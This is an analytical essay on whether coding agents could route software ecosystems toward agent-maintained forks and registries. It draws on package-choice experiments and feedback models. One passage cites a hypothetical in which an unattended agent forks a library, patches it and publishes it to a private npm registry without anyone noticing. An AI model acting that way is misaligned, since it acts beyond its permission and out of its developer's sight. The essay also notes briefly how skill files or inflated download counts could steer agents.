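# Could coding agents route software ecosystems toward agent-maintained forks and registries?

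## Packages, registries, forks and the claim to be tested

A software ecosystem consists of reusable code, the people and companies that maintain it, and the services that deliver it to other programs. Modern programs rely heavily on this code, and until recently human developers chose which code to use. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and install software to complete programming tasks, now make some of those choices. They have also begun to maintain some of the code. Agents could therefore steer users away from original projects and toward copies and delivery services that other agents run, and each round of use could make the next more likely.

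### How a name becomes code

A package is a published unit of reusable code that other software can install. Registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, store packages and deliver them by name and version. When a developer types an install command, a program called a package manager contacts the registry listed in its settings. The registry returns the versions available under the requested name, and the package manager downloads one of them. *Package management is naming all the way down* (2026) describes the registry as a lookup context, because the same name can lead to different code on a different registry. A registry's operator can therefore affect more software than the maintainer of a single package in it.

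A dependency is a package that a piece of software needs. Developers list their dependencies in a file called a manifest, usually as a name plus a range of acceptable versions. Those packages can have dependencies of their own, so the package manager works through their lists too until it finds a set of compatible versions. A dependency of a dependency is called transitive, and the developer may never have seen its name.

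A manifest that specifies version ranges can install different code next month. A lockfile prevents this. npm's lockfile, as described in *package-lock.json*, records the exact version of every package in the tree, the address it came from, and a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Developers store the lockfile with the project so that colleagues and build servers install an identical tree. *Categorizing package manager clients* (2025) notes that Go achieves repeatable installs without a lockfile and forbids packages from running scripts during installation, whereas npm allows them.

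Existing projects therefore keep using the package names they already depend on. They won't install a copy of a package, however good, until someone edits a manifest, changes the registry address or takes control of the old name.

### Forks, rewrites and private copies

*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of fork. On GitHub, developers often propose a change to a project by copying it, editing the copy and asking the original project, known as upstream, to accept the edit. This copy is a contribution fork, which the paper calls a "social fork". A hard fork also starts as a copy but continues as an independent project, typically with a new name and direction. Many hard forks begin as contribution forks and gradually diverge from upstream. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) cites research showing that hard forks are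 usually run by different people who have little contact with the original project, so users who switch to a hard fork generally get new maintainers too.

A reimplementation reproduces what a project does in new code, without copying its source. Agents make this category less clear because they can rewrite a project with the original open in their workspace. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes such rewrites from independent implementations, whose authors worked without the original at hand. A rewrite may derive from the upstream project even if the two share few lines.

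Other copies never leave the project that made them. MIT CSAIL's *Package Management and Dependency Management* describes "vendoring", in which developers put a dependency's entire source code into their own repository and stop fetching it from a registry. An essay republished by O'Reilly describes a hypothetical case in which one of ten agents running in parallel forks a library, patches it and publishes it to a private npm repository, unnoticed, while the developer is at lunch. The essay has no data to support this prediction. Even if it comes true, private copies would spread use across thousands of variants, whereas the claim being tested requires use to concentrate on a few public ones.

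A project is agent-maintained when coding agents make most of its routine changes, merges and releases, regardless of how much humans review them. Code written by an agent is not necessarily maintained by one. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports conflicting findings on who maintains such code. One study found that the agent that wrote the code makes most of the follow-up fixes, while another found that human developers do most of the maintenance.

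### One request, from prompt to install

A developer working on a Python project might ask an agent to "add a date parser". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as gathering context, acting and verifying the results, in phases that blend into one another. The choice of package can depend on any of these phases.

The agent first reads the project. If the manifest already lists python-dateutil, a common date library, using it may be the best choice. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as a sample task. The agent must fix failing date tests without adding dependencies. It passes if it calls dateutil's parser and fails if it adds another package or writes its own parsing code.

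If the project has nothing suitable, the model recalls a name from patterns in its training data before any lookup, and names are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, the dateutil library is called python-dateutil on PyPI because someone had already taken "dateutil". A registry returns whatever package has the requested name, and attackers exploit this by registering misspelt and invented names. Recalled versions can also be outdated. *YUL* (2026) proposes a check on the versions that agents write down. In its tests, agents declared an already outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek.

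The agent may then search the registry or the web, if its settings allow. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the company's Codex cloud agent has no internet access by default once setup has finished, so it has only what it recalls and whatever the setup installed. A developer can switch access on and limit it to a preset list of domains that includes npm and PyPI. A skill file, a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task, can also shape the search. It might include an instruction to check a package's last release before proposing it, or name a preferred package.

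The agent then ranks the candidates by how well they fit the request and the surrounding code, though it may never write out a list. The surrounding code can strongly influence the choice. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four agents built on models from two providers worked in repositories with no earlier example to follow, and they chose the same default way of writing a feature in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did it the opposite way, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. The study tested choices of coding pattern rather than package, but agents are probably also more likely to choose dateutil when a project's other files already use it.

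To install the package, the agent adds its name to the manifest or runs the package manager. python-dateutil depends on a small compatibility package called six, so installing it brings in two packages. A person may or may not review this step. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts of all kinds, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most of those prompts by default with a check by a second model, which allows dependencies that the project already declares. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reproduces the rules as of March, when that exemption did not cover package names the agent had picked itself.

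Last, the agent runs the tests, which check whether dates parse correctly but not who maintains the parser. Once the agent commits the manifest and any lockfile, later builds use the same package without anyone choosing it again.

### The five links

For agents to route an ecosystem toward agent-maintained suppliers in a self-feeding loop, five claims must all hold:

1. Agents make the choice of package.
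2. Their choices are skewed.
3. The skew points toward agent-maintained forks or registries.
4. The resulting use makes later choices more skewed.
5. Leaving becomes costly.

A high agent-decided share, meaning the fraction of new installs in which an agent rather than a person picks the package, would support the first claim. The claim would be weaker if the share were low because developers name packages in their prompts or employers keep approved lists. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents, and 45% of those changes were additions. Some of those additions may be packages that a person asked for by name. Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a plan for an experiment, that an agent can bring in a library without mentioning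 it in its reply, so developers may not know which packages the agent chose.

Agents can also write code themselves, such as a date parser, instead of installing a package, in which case neither the upstream package nor any fork gains an install. The benchmark *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of picks, compared with 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. Amplifying, which produced the benchmark, sells such benchmarks to software vendors.

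Concentrated choices are not enough to show that an agent's preferences are skewed. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports the first round of Amplifying's survey, which gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, received 94% of the picks in its category, and Stripe received 91% in payments. These may simply be the best products; Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate quality from frequency in the training data. A preference that persists when two packages do the same job equally well would be better evidence of a skew. Choices that match those of careful developers would be evidence against one, and *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) provides some evidence of this kind. It found that the dependencies agents added were mostly testing and development tools, and that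 agents' library choices followed the norms of each language.

The argument depends mostly on the direction of the skew, which is also the point with the least evidence. A model that favours famous packages will normally favour upstream, since a new fork has few users and little presence in the training data. A strong skew could therefore protect the originals, and the essay that O'Reilly republished predicts that big projects will keep growing for that reason. The decisive test would offer an agent an upstream package and an agent-maintained fork with the same functions, and record which it installs. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) is the closest, and examines whether models favour products from the company that made them. Such a preference would matter if that company also ran a fork or a registry.

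Even if a model had no preference among registries, its settings could steer it toward some of them, because a company that decides which registries its agent can reach also decides which ones can gain users. The current defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic favour established suppliers, though either company could change them. OpenAI's preset list consists mostly of familiar public sites. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an automated check that blocks installs bypassing a company's internal registry, once the agent has information that the registry exists. The check also blocks a switch to a third-party registry mirror that does not fit the task.

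A package's use could make agents more likely to choose it later, through training data, the code already in repositories, or download counts that agents consult. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) gives a reason to expect some feedback of this kind. Across six models, 11.17% of pairs of comparable libraries showed a significant gap in the quality of the code that the models wrote with them. If developers drift toward the libraries that models handle well, later models will have more examples of those libraries to learn from, and the paper warns of a winner-takes-all market. Confirming this would take evidence that installs by agents increased a package's share of later models' choices, beyond the effect of whatever first made the package popular.

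A package's lead among agents can vanish quickly, however. Lulla and colleagues note that Drizzle, a database library, entirely replaced its rival Prisma in Claude Code's recommendations from one model version to the next. This complicates the argument for both sides, because a fork can overtake upstream only if newcomers can displace established packages. Whether feedback makes a small preference grow or fade is a mathematical question that depends on the preference's size and the strength of the forces against it.

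How hard it is to leave a fork or registry depends largely on how many files must change and how many tests break. A fork that keeps upstream's interface is easy to leave, perhaps by editing one line of a manifest and regenerating the lockfile. A fork with features that other packages have come to rely on is hard to leave, and so is a registry that hosts code available nowhere else. Agents may make leaving easier, since they can carry out the migration. If an agent can move a typical project back to upstream in an hour, the fifth claim fails. The claim becomes much more plausible if upstream's maintainers have dispersed in the meantime and there is no current version to return to.

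### Malicious code, dependence and the case for forks

The danger from malicious code is separate from the danger that agents will route ecosystems toward agent-maintained forks and registries, though the two are easy to confuse. An attacker can do damage through a single install if an agent fetches the wrong package, without needing market share or a feedback loop. On npm, a script inside that package can run before anyone has used it. Defences include sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, and scanners that look for hostile code.

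A software ecosystem can come to depend on a few machine-run suppliers without any malicious packages or other security incidents. A handful of operators would then decide what gets fixed, on what terms and for how long, and one agent's mistaken change would spread to all their users through ordinary updates. A lockfile hash doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms that a file matches the recorded one. Users would need working alternatives and a practical way to switch back. Dependence also makes security breaches more harmful, because one stolen account reaches more people when there are fewer suppliers. But a poisoned package is not evidence that an ecosystem is moving toward agent-run forks.

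Some moves to a fork are good for users. When maintainers abandon a package, its bugs and known vulnerabilities go unfixed. Zhou and colleagues list reviving an abandoned project among the common motives for hard forks, and give the example of the Apache web server, which took over from NCSA HTTPd in the 1990s. They also interviewed 18 open-source maintainers and found that the stigma around hard forks had largely gone. Agents could revive packages that are too small or too dull to attract volunteers.

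The traditional objection to forks is that they split scarce labour and duplicate repairs. For example, Marlin, a firmware project for 3D printers, fixed one problem two years after its hard fork Ultimaker had fixed it. The objection is much weaker when nobody is left working on the original project. Users then need to know whether the original was truly abandoned, who is responsible for the fork's releases, and whether the original could adopt the fork's fixes if work on it resumed. If agents turn out to send users to forks, how much of that movement is harmful will depend on the state of the original projects.

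## How a small preference could reinforce itself

Economists say a product has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Where returns diminish, each adoption makes the next one less attractive, and rival products tend to share the market. The fourth of the five links, in which use makes later choices more skewed, is a claim about increasing returns. These returns help agent-maintained forks only if they favour the forks over the upstream projects, which usually start with most of the users.

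### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the classic model of this process. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), works through the mechanism in detail.

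Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each keeps the technology they choose. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted it. An R-type gets aR + r·nA from A and bR + r·nB from B, where aR and bR are the payoffs with no earlier adopters, nA and nB count each technology's earlier adopters, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. R-types therefore choose A until B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r adopters. Similarly, S-types choose B until A's lead passes a limit of its own.

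While the lead is small, each type chooses the technology it prefers, and the lead drifts up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Eventually it crosses one of the limits. From then on, both types choose the leader, so its lead keeps growing. If A needs a lead of 10 to win over the S-types and B needs a lead of 20 to win over the R-types, A has a two-thirds chance of taking the whole market, but nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

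Increasing returns don't always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that competing technologies can both survive if the gains from adoption level off. Those gains probably do level off for many packages. For example, a date parser that ten thousand projects have already tested would gain little from being tested by ten thousand more.

Both technologies in Arthur's model also start with no users, whereas a fork competes with an upstream project that may already be far beyond the point at which everyone chooses it. Increasing returns would then keep the fork out. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology. A company that runs both a coding agent and a fork would break that assumption, and could push the fork through the early period when having few users puts it at a disadvantage.

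### Copying without a preference

The Pólya urn models adopters who have no preferences of their own and only copy one another. The urn starts with one white ball for the fork and 19 black balls for upstream. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so each white draw makes another white draw more likely.

Yet the expected share of white balls stays at 5%, however many balls are drawn, because each colour is added in proportion to its current share. Early luck has a lasting effect, so one run might settle near 2% and another near 12% even though neither colour is better. Agents that copied popularity in this way would preserve chance differences, but they would not raise the expected combined share of forks unless they were biased toward forks. A stronger than proportional response to popularity would help only a fork that was already ahead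 of upstream.

### A fork against upstream

A short equation can show how a bias toward the fork and the response to popularity interact. Let x be the fork's resting share, meaning the share of installs between fork and upstream at which the process stops moving:

x = (1 − a)h + a·g(x)

g(x) = b·x^k / (b·x^k + (1 − x)^k)

Here a is the agent-decided share, h is the share that people would give the fork, and g(x) is the share that agents give the fork when its current share is x. The bias b multiplies the fork's odds, so b = 4 means agents choose it at four times the odds its popularity alone would give. The exponent k is the agents' sensitivity to popularity. At k = 1 they follow popularity in proportion, while at k = 2 they square the odds, which turns a 19-to-1 disadvantage into 361 to 1.

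The table sets h at 5%. All the values are illustrative and fitted to no data.

| k | b | a | Resting share of the fork | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any below 1 | 5% | none |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | about 38% | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | about 2.5% | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | about 0.5% or 89% | about 56% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | about 0.5% or 90% | about 22% |

With k = 1 and b = 1, agents only reproduce the existing shares, and the people who choose for themselves keep the fork's share at 5%. As in the urn, popularity feedback does not amplify anything here.

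With a bias of 4, the fork's share rises from 5% to about 38%. In the first round, agents give the fork 17% of their installs and people still give it 5%. Each group decides half of the installs, so the fork's overall share rises to 11%. Agents then respond to the new figure, and the share rises to 19%, then 27%, before levelling off. The bias alone accounts for the rise from 5% to 11%, and feedback accounts for the rest. A round is the time that agents' information takes to catch up with actual use, which could be a day for a download count or many months for training data. If agents instead prefer upstream by 4 to 1, the fork's share falls to about 3%.

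At k = 2 and b = 1, agents choose the fork about once in 362 installs when it starts at a 5% share. They have no bias against the fork itself, but they favor popular packages so strongly that it nearly disappears from the half of the market they control. Its overall share therefore falls to about 2.5%, almost all of it from people.

Raising the agent-decided share of installs, a, to 0.9 creates a tipping point at 56%. If the fork's share is above that level, agents raise it to 89%, and if it is below, they reduce it to about 0.5%. For unbiased agents with k = 2, a tipping point exists only once they decide about 82% of installs. A bias of 4 lowers that threshold to about 59%, and at a = 0.9 it lowers the tipping point from 56% to about 22%.

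Even that is far above 5%. A fork that starts with only the share people would give it, h, gains ground if the bias b exceeds ((1 − h)/h)^(k − 1). Any bias above 1 is enough when k = 1, but when k = 2 and h = 5%, the bias must exceed 19, the ratio of upstream's share to the fork's. A small preference can therefore reinforce itself when agents respond mildly to popularity, but not when they respond strongly. A stronger response makes a takeover harder to start, though more complete if it happens.

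A fork could still pass the tipping point without growing gradually if its operator gained control of the upstream package's name or an agent provider made the fork a default. Either event would move many installs at once. The equation does not estimate how likely such events are.

### What could carry the feedback

Training data is the slowest channel, because new uses of a package can affect only the models trained later. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming problems to solve in nine languages, and found much higher success rates in mainstream languages than in niche ones. They say the pattern is consistent with a feedback loop, but they cannot separate any amplification by AI from advantages the popular languages already had.

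This advantage may matter less between a fork and its upstream than between two languages. If the fork keeps upstream's interface, code written for one also works with the other. A model therefore learns how to use the fork from every upstream example, but it doesn't learn to write the fork's name by default.

The best evidence that suggestions alter the market is a natural experiment. GitHub Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool, fully supported Python but not R. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) compares 1,351 packages published for both languages, over the 36 months around the expansion of access to Copilot in October 2021. Python's dependencies became more concentrated relative to R's. The change was equivalent to losing about 28 of 961 equally used packages, or 3%. A comparison of Rust with Haskell gave a similar result.

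The gains in new dependents went to packages that other projects already relied on most. In a separate test, Copilot-type models suggested packages from the top quarter 2.33 times as often. This supports the part of the loop in which models affect use, and it favours incumbents. Batikas did not test whether the added use changed later models. A package's raw frequency in the training data did not predict its gains, but the models' actual suggestions did, which counts against a simple version of the training-data channel. Publishing large amounts of code that uses a fork might therefore achieve little.

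Download counts and GitHub stars could carry feedback much faster, because an agent can look them up before choosing. People seem hard to sway with small changes in these numbers. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran two field experiments on Python packages. In one, they added stars to 100 of 622 new packages, using purchased stars for 25 of those 100. In the other, they used a script to raise the median download count from about 20 to 100. After three months, neither experiment showed a detectable effect on later downloads. The increases were small, and Shen and Sood do not rule out an effect from larger ones. The results are also weak evidence about agents, which may check a count every time if their instructions tell them to.

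The metric used can decide which project looks more popular. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building agents, reports that Microsoft's AutoGen ranks third by stars but only 13th by downloads. The likely reason is that AutoGen collected its stars before a fork called AG2 split its users. Stars stay with the original repository when users leave, so an agent that ranks by stars would tend to favour upstream for years after a split, while a ranking by recent downloads would reflect the change sooner. Downloads can also mislead, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly without anyone choosing it again, and they are easy to fake. *How to Ruin All of Package Management* (2025) recounts how tea.xyz, which promised maintainers cryptocurrency based on measures such as downloads and dependents, led to a flood of empty packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. A fork's operator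 could use the same methods to inflate its apparent share.

Search results may also reinforce a preference, because a search engine may rank a fork higher once more pages mention it, and agents now write many of the tutorials and README files that search engines index. A skill file that names a fork, by contrast, raises b directly, however few users the fork has. It becomes part of a feedback loop only if the fork's growing use leads more developers, or their agents, to copy that file into new projects. Nobody appears to have measured how strong either effect is for forks.

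### What holds the shares in place

Lockfiles mostly affect how fast the fork gains share. Suppose only a tenth of projects reconsider their choice in each round. In the example with k = 1 and b = 4, the fork's share would then rise from 5% to 5.6% in the first round, instead of to 11%. It would still settle at 38%, but it would take far longer to get there, and conditions could change in the meantime.

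Transitive dependencies can change the resting share itself. An agent that adds a package usually doesn't choose that package's dependencies, because other maintainers already have. The average application has 180 dependencies, according to a Sonatype report cited in Petabridge's *AI Won't Kill Open Source*, so the agent's own choices may be a small part of the total. If half of all installs are transitive and still use the upstream package, agents that make 90% of the direct choices decide only 45% of installs. That is too little for a tipping point even with k = 2 and b = 4. This protection weakens if agents also maintain the intermediate packages, since they could then replace upstream for everyone downstream of those packages.

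New model versions can reset the bias before it accumulates, as when Drizzle displaced Prisma in Claude Code's recommendations. A reset could favour a fork as easily as upstream, though models have generally recommended established libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries models recommended had a median age of more than seven years. Such models would be unlikely to choose a fork created this year unless they got information about it from outside their training data.

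### When upstream loses its income

A fork can also gain because upstream deteriorates. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how agents could cause this deterioration. "Vibe coding" here means building software through an AI agent, often without reading a package's documentation, reporting its bugs or otherwise contacting its maintainers.

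In the model, a developer must do the work of building a package before knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to publish it, which requires further work on packaging, documentation and maintenance. Publishing is worthwhile only if enough users bring a reward, such as reputation, job offers, consulting work or sales of a paid version. Each user picks a package according to its quality and fit, then chooses whether to use it directly or through an agent. Agents make existing packages easier to use, which also makes new software easier to build, since developers build it partly from those packages.

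The result then depends on the assumption that only direct users reward maintainers. If agents handle 70% of use, the reward per user falls by 70%. In the paper's main example, development costs also fall by about 12%, but that could compensate for a drop of only about 11% in the reward per user. The number of published packages falls by 70%. With the same parameter values, the model's formulas give a drop of about 36% in users' welfare, even though agents have made every remaining package easier to use.

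Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, fits this account. Koren and colleagues quote its creator as saying that documentation traffic has fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue has fallen close to 80%, even though the toolkit is more popular than ever. But one company's losses can have other causes, and Tailwind's business depended unusually heavily on visits to its documentation.

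The assumption about rewards has attracted the most criticism. *Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a developer's blog post, disputes that projects depend so much on contact with their users. Many maintainers are paid employees of companies that need the software, and the paper itself cites an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time. The model can accommodate such funding, but if users who work through agents bring in nothing, 84% of maintainers' revenue must come from sources unrelated to how people use the software. Koren and colleagues judge that many ecosystems fall well short of that. Their numbers are also uncertain, because they had no direct estimate of how readily users substitute one package for another and borrowed one from a study of video games.

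Critics also point to rising use. Petabridge, an open-source software company, cites an 87% annual increase in requests to PyPI, and Probabl's *Data deep dive #1* reports that downloads of the machine-learning library scikit-learn rose 93% in a year, to more than 2 billion. These figures are consistent with the model, in which downloads can rise while contact with maintainers falls. Evidence about contributions is a better test. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot use increased code contributions to projects by 5.9%. This counts against any claim that AI simply drains effort from open source. But Copilot in that period mostly helped developers who were still doing the work themselves. The model also predicts more development in that situation, with harmful effects beginning when agents stand between maintainers and their users.

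Maintainers may also receive too many outside contributions. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes how AI-generated contributions burden reviewers and lead projects to restrict outside participation. These restrictions save time now but keep newcomers from becoming maintainers. Upstream projects could therefore decline even with secure funding, and paying maintainers for each use, as Koren and colleagues propose, would not fix that.

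The model contains no forks, and its agents affect how people use a package but not which one they choose, so it does not predict a move to agent-maintained suppliers. It does suggest how h, the share that people would give a fork, could rise. An agent-maintained fork might need less human labour and so survive on rewards too small to sustain upstream, although the paper doesn't examine this possibility. If upstream's decline raised h from 5% to 25%, with k = 2, b = 4 and a = 0.9 as before, a fork that started at 25% would be above the tipping point, and its share would climb to about 92%. When h is 5% and the fork starts at 5%, the same agents reduce its share to about 0.5%.

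## Experiments on which packages models choose

A new fork can gain on upstream only if agents favour it enough to make up for its small share of users. Researchers can test what agents favour by giving models a programming task that names no package and recording what they import or install. No such experiment has estimated b, the bias toward a fork, or k, the sensitivity to popularity. The experiments do show which packages models have favoured, and that some of their choices have changed between model versions.

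### Established libraries in the models of 2024

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed early experiment. It tested eight models released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models. All are now generations old, so the results may not describe current agents.

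Twist and colleagues took their tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions. They kept the 525 problems whose solutions use an external library, meaning one that doesn't come with Python, and whose descriptions don't name that library. Each model answered every problem three times, with instructions to use an external library of its choice.

The three libraries that all eight models used most were NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Models used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 problems whose reference solutions don't use it. Up to 45% of the problems for which models imported NumPy had a reference solution that didn't use it. Some of this use may have been reasonable, since a reference solution is only one way to solve a problem.

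Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across the 525 problems. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, pointing out that more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads. But the reference solutions to the same problems use only 34 libraries, so a careful programmer might have imported about as few.

Comparisons between rival libraries are more informative. Pandas appeared in answers to 58% of the problems. Polars, a newer library with similar functions, appeared in none, although its GitHub stars were growing twice as fast. Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects, such as a web scraper and a web server. Every model used Requests and BeautifulSoup for every web scraper. For the web server, models used Flask in 88% of responses and the faster-growing FastAPI in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was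 an exception, using FastAPI in 48% of its responses and Flask in 39%.

These results suggest a popularity preference, a tendency to choose widely used packages more than the task calls for. They don't fully establish one, because star growth measures attention and the newer library may not have suited the task better. Either way, a new fork would have fared badly with these models, which never chose Polars even though it had existed since 2020 and had a large following.

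Twist and colleagues also checked whether models use the libraries they recommend. They asked each model to rank the best libraries for the five projects, then compared that ranking with the libraries it had used. Only nine of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation, and those correlations were moderate, between 0.41 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The number is low partly because several models used only one or two libraries for a project, which left little to rank.

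The mismatch was clearer for programming languages. In five projects where Python is a poor fit, mostly because speed matters, the language a model used most matched its top recommendation in only 7 of 40 cases. Models used Python most in 23 of the 40 and never used Rust. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar inconsistency in coding style. Models often preferred one style when they saw it described and the opposite style when they judged actual code. The more consistent models frequently changed their preference when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

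An agent's stated opinion of agent-maintained forks would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would install one. A good experiment would record installs and vary whether the agent sees the fork or the original package first.

### Signs of the same preference in other tests

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, without telling them to use a library or adding any other instructions. The answers imported 87 distinct libraries. Of these, 47 (54%) were third-party packages, 36 came with Python, and the researchers could not match the other four to either group. The median third-party library had 6,962 GitHub stars and 1,140 dependent projects. This again suggests that models favor established packages, but the questions date from 2018 to 2023 and some name a library that the asker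 was already using, so people had made part of the choice before the models answered.

Most of the unmatched libraries, such as python-dateutil, are imported under one name and published on the registry under another. A fork can likewise keep upstream's import name while publishing under a new registry name. The generated code would then look the same whichever package a developer had installed. Both this study and the one by Twist and colleagues count import statements, so neither could detect a move to such a fork. The change would appear only in the install command or the manifest.

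*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten recent models and found that, when choosing versions, they still mostly picked a few popular releases. These releases were 9 to 31 months older than each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. All ten model families specified the same small set of vulnerable versions. If models choose package names in a similar way, a fork would need to be well known a year or more before the cutoff to become a default. A model that searches a registry before choosing could find the fork sooner.

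*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) provides rare evidence on how agents choose between similar packages. It covered 400 AI-written web applications, some of them written from prompts that listed security requirements without naming packages. For needs such as password hashing, some agents chose bcrypt, sqlite3 or connect-sqlite3, while others chose bcryptjs, argon2 or better-sqlite3, which met the same requirements. Of the applications written from the security prompts, 79 used Node.js and declared at least one of these packages. The 67 that included any package from the first group had an average of 5.1 high-severity security advisories, while the 12 that used only packages from the second group had none.

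Bcryptjs is a reimplementation of bcrypt in plain JavaScript, so choosing between them comes close to choosing between an original and its copy. The agents mostly chose packages that brought in more known vulnerabilities than the available alternatives. But the researchers grouped the packages after seeing the results, and they didn't test whether popularity caused the choices. They suggest that naming the safer packages in the prompt would remove most or all of the advisories. If so, a prompt or skill file that named a fork could probably redirect agents just as easily, whether or not the fork was safer.

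Popularity may also sway models outside programming. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and used Wikipedia data to measure how popular each option was. The models' bias toward popular options was strongest on questions designed as popularity traps. Because these questions have known correct answers, the study avoids a difficulty in the package experiments, where the popular choice may be the best one.

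Models may choose from a narrow range of packages in experiments partly because the tasks are small and self-contained. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* counted 3,988 distinct external packages in 7,888 pull requests, far more than appeared in any of these experiments.

### Why familiar tools may work better

A model could favour familiar tools because it gets better results with them. Tests of five models by Gu and colleagues show that familiarity matters most for languages with little popular code. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80% of the programming problems on its first attempt in Python. It solved 77% in Go and 71% in Rust, although each had less than a quarter as many GitHub repositories with over 100 stars as Python. It solved only 24% in Erlang, which had 1,200 such repositories compared with Rust's 38,000, and 21% in Racket.

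This model did much worse only in languages with very little public code. Beyond some point, extra popularity made little difference. Weaker models seem to need more examples. Qwen3-Turbo, for instance, solved 37% of the problems in Python but 2% in Rust. If the same pattern holds for packages, better models should make less popular packages easier to use, as long as some public code exists for them.

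Gu and colleagues also had three AI coding tools, running Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5, build 17 applications on six combinations of web frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tool. Established combinations such as React with Express usually worked within one to three attempts. SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five, and some applications never worked. Because the frameworks were assigned, the experiment measured how well the tools used them, not which ones the tools would choose. Failures could still influence choice if an agent or developer abandons a package after several failed attempts.

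If a fork's maintainers give it its own interface to keep users from switching back, agents will probably make more mistakes with it until enough examples exist. The new interface could therefore slow the growth that the fourth link requires.

### Defaults that changed between model versions

The best evidence on recent agents comes from Amplifying's surveys of Claude Code, which use four new, mostly empty projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python web service, a browser application and a command-line tool. The prompts cover 20 categories of tool but never name a specific tool, as in "add caching" or "add user authentication". Amplifying ran each prompt three times per model and erased the agent's changes after every response.

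Besides benchmarks, Amplifying sells tests that show toolmakers how changes to documentation and skill files affect agents' work. The company therefore has an interest in finding that agents' choices matter and that vendors can influence them. A fork's operator could buy the same services.

In the February 2026 round, Ong and Vikati found that Prisma's share of database-library picks for the Next.js project fell from 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40% with Opus 4.5 and none with Opus 4.6. All the other picks were Drizzle. In the July edition, Amplifying found that Fable 5 chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. Celery, a long-established Python job queue, fell from 100% of picks in its category with Sonnet 4.5 to none with Opus 4.6.

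Some very popular packages did badly throughout. Redux, once the standard way to manage data in React applications, received none of the 88 picks in its category in February, though the models mentioned it 23 times. Among JavaScript testing tools, Vitest received 101 picks and the older Jest received 7. By early 2026, popularity alone was a poor predictor of what Claude Code would choose, so the results from the 2024 models may not apply to newer ones.

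However, the models didn't always choose newer packages. In the Python project, the three earlier models chose SQLModel for database access in 72% of picks. Fable 5 chose SQLAlchemy 73% of the time, although SQLAlchemy is much older and SQLModel is a layer on top of it. Amplifying describes the newcomers that gained in its July edition as leaner than the tools they displaced. A preference for fewer layers, unlike a preference for novelty, would also fit the SQLAlchemy result.

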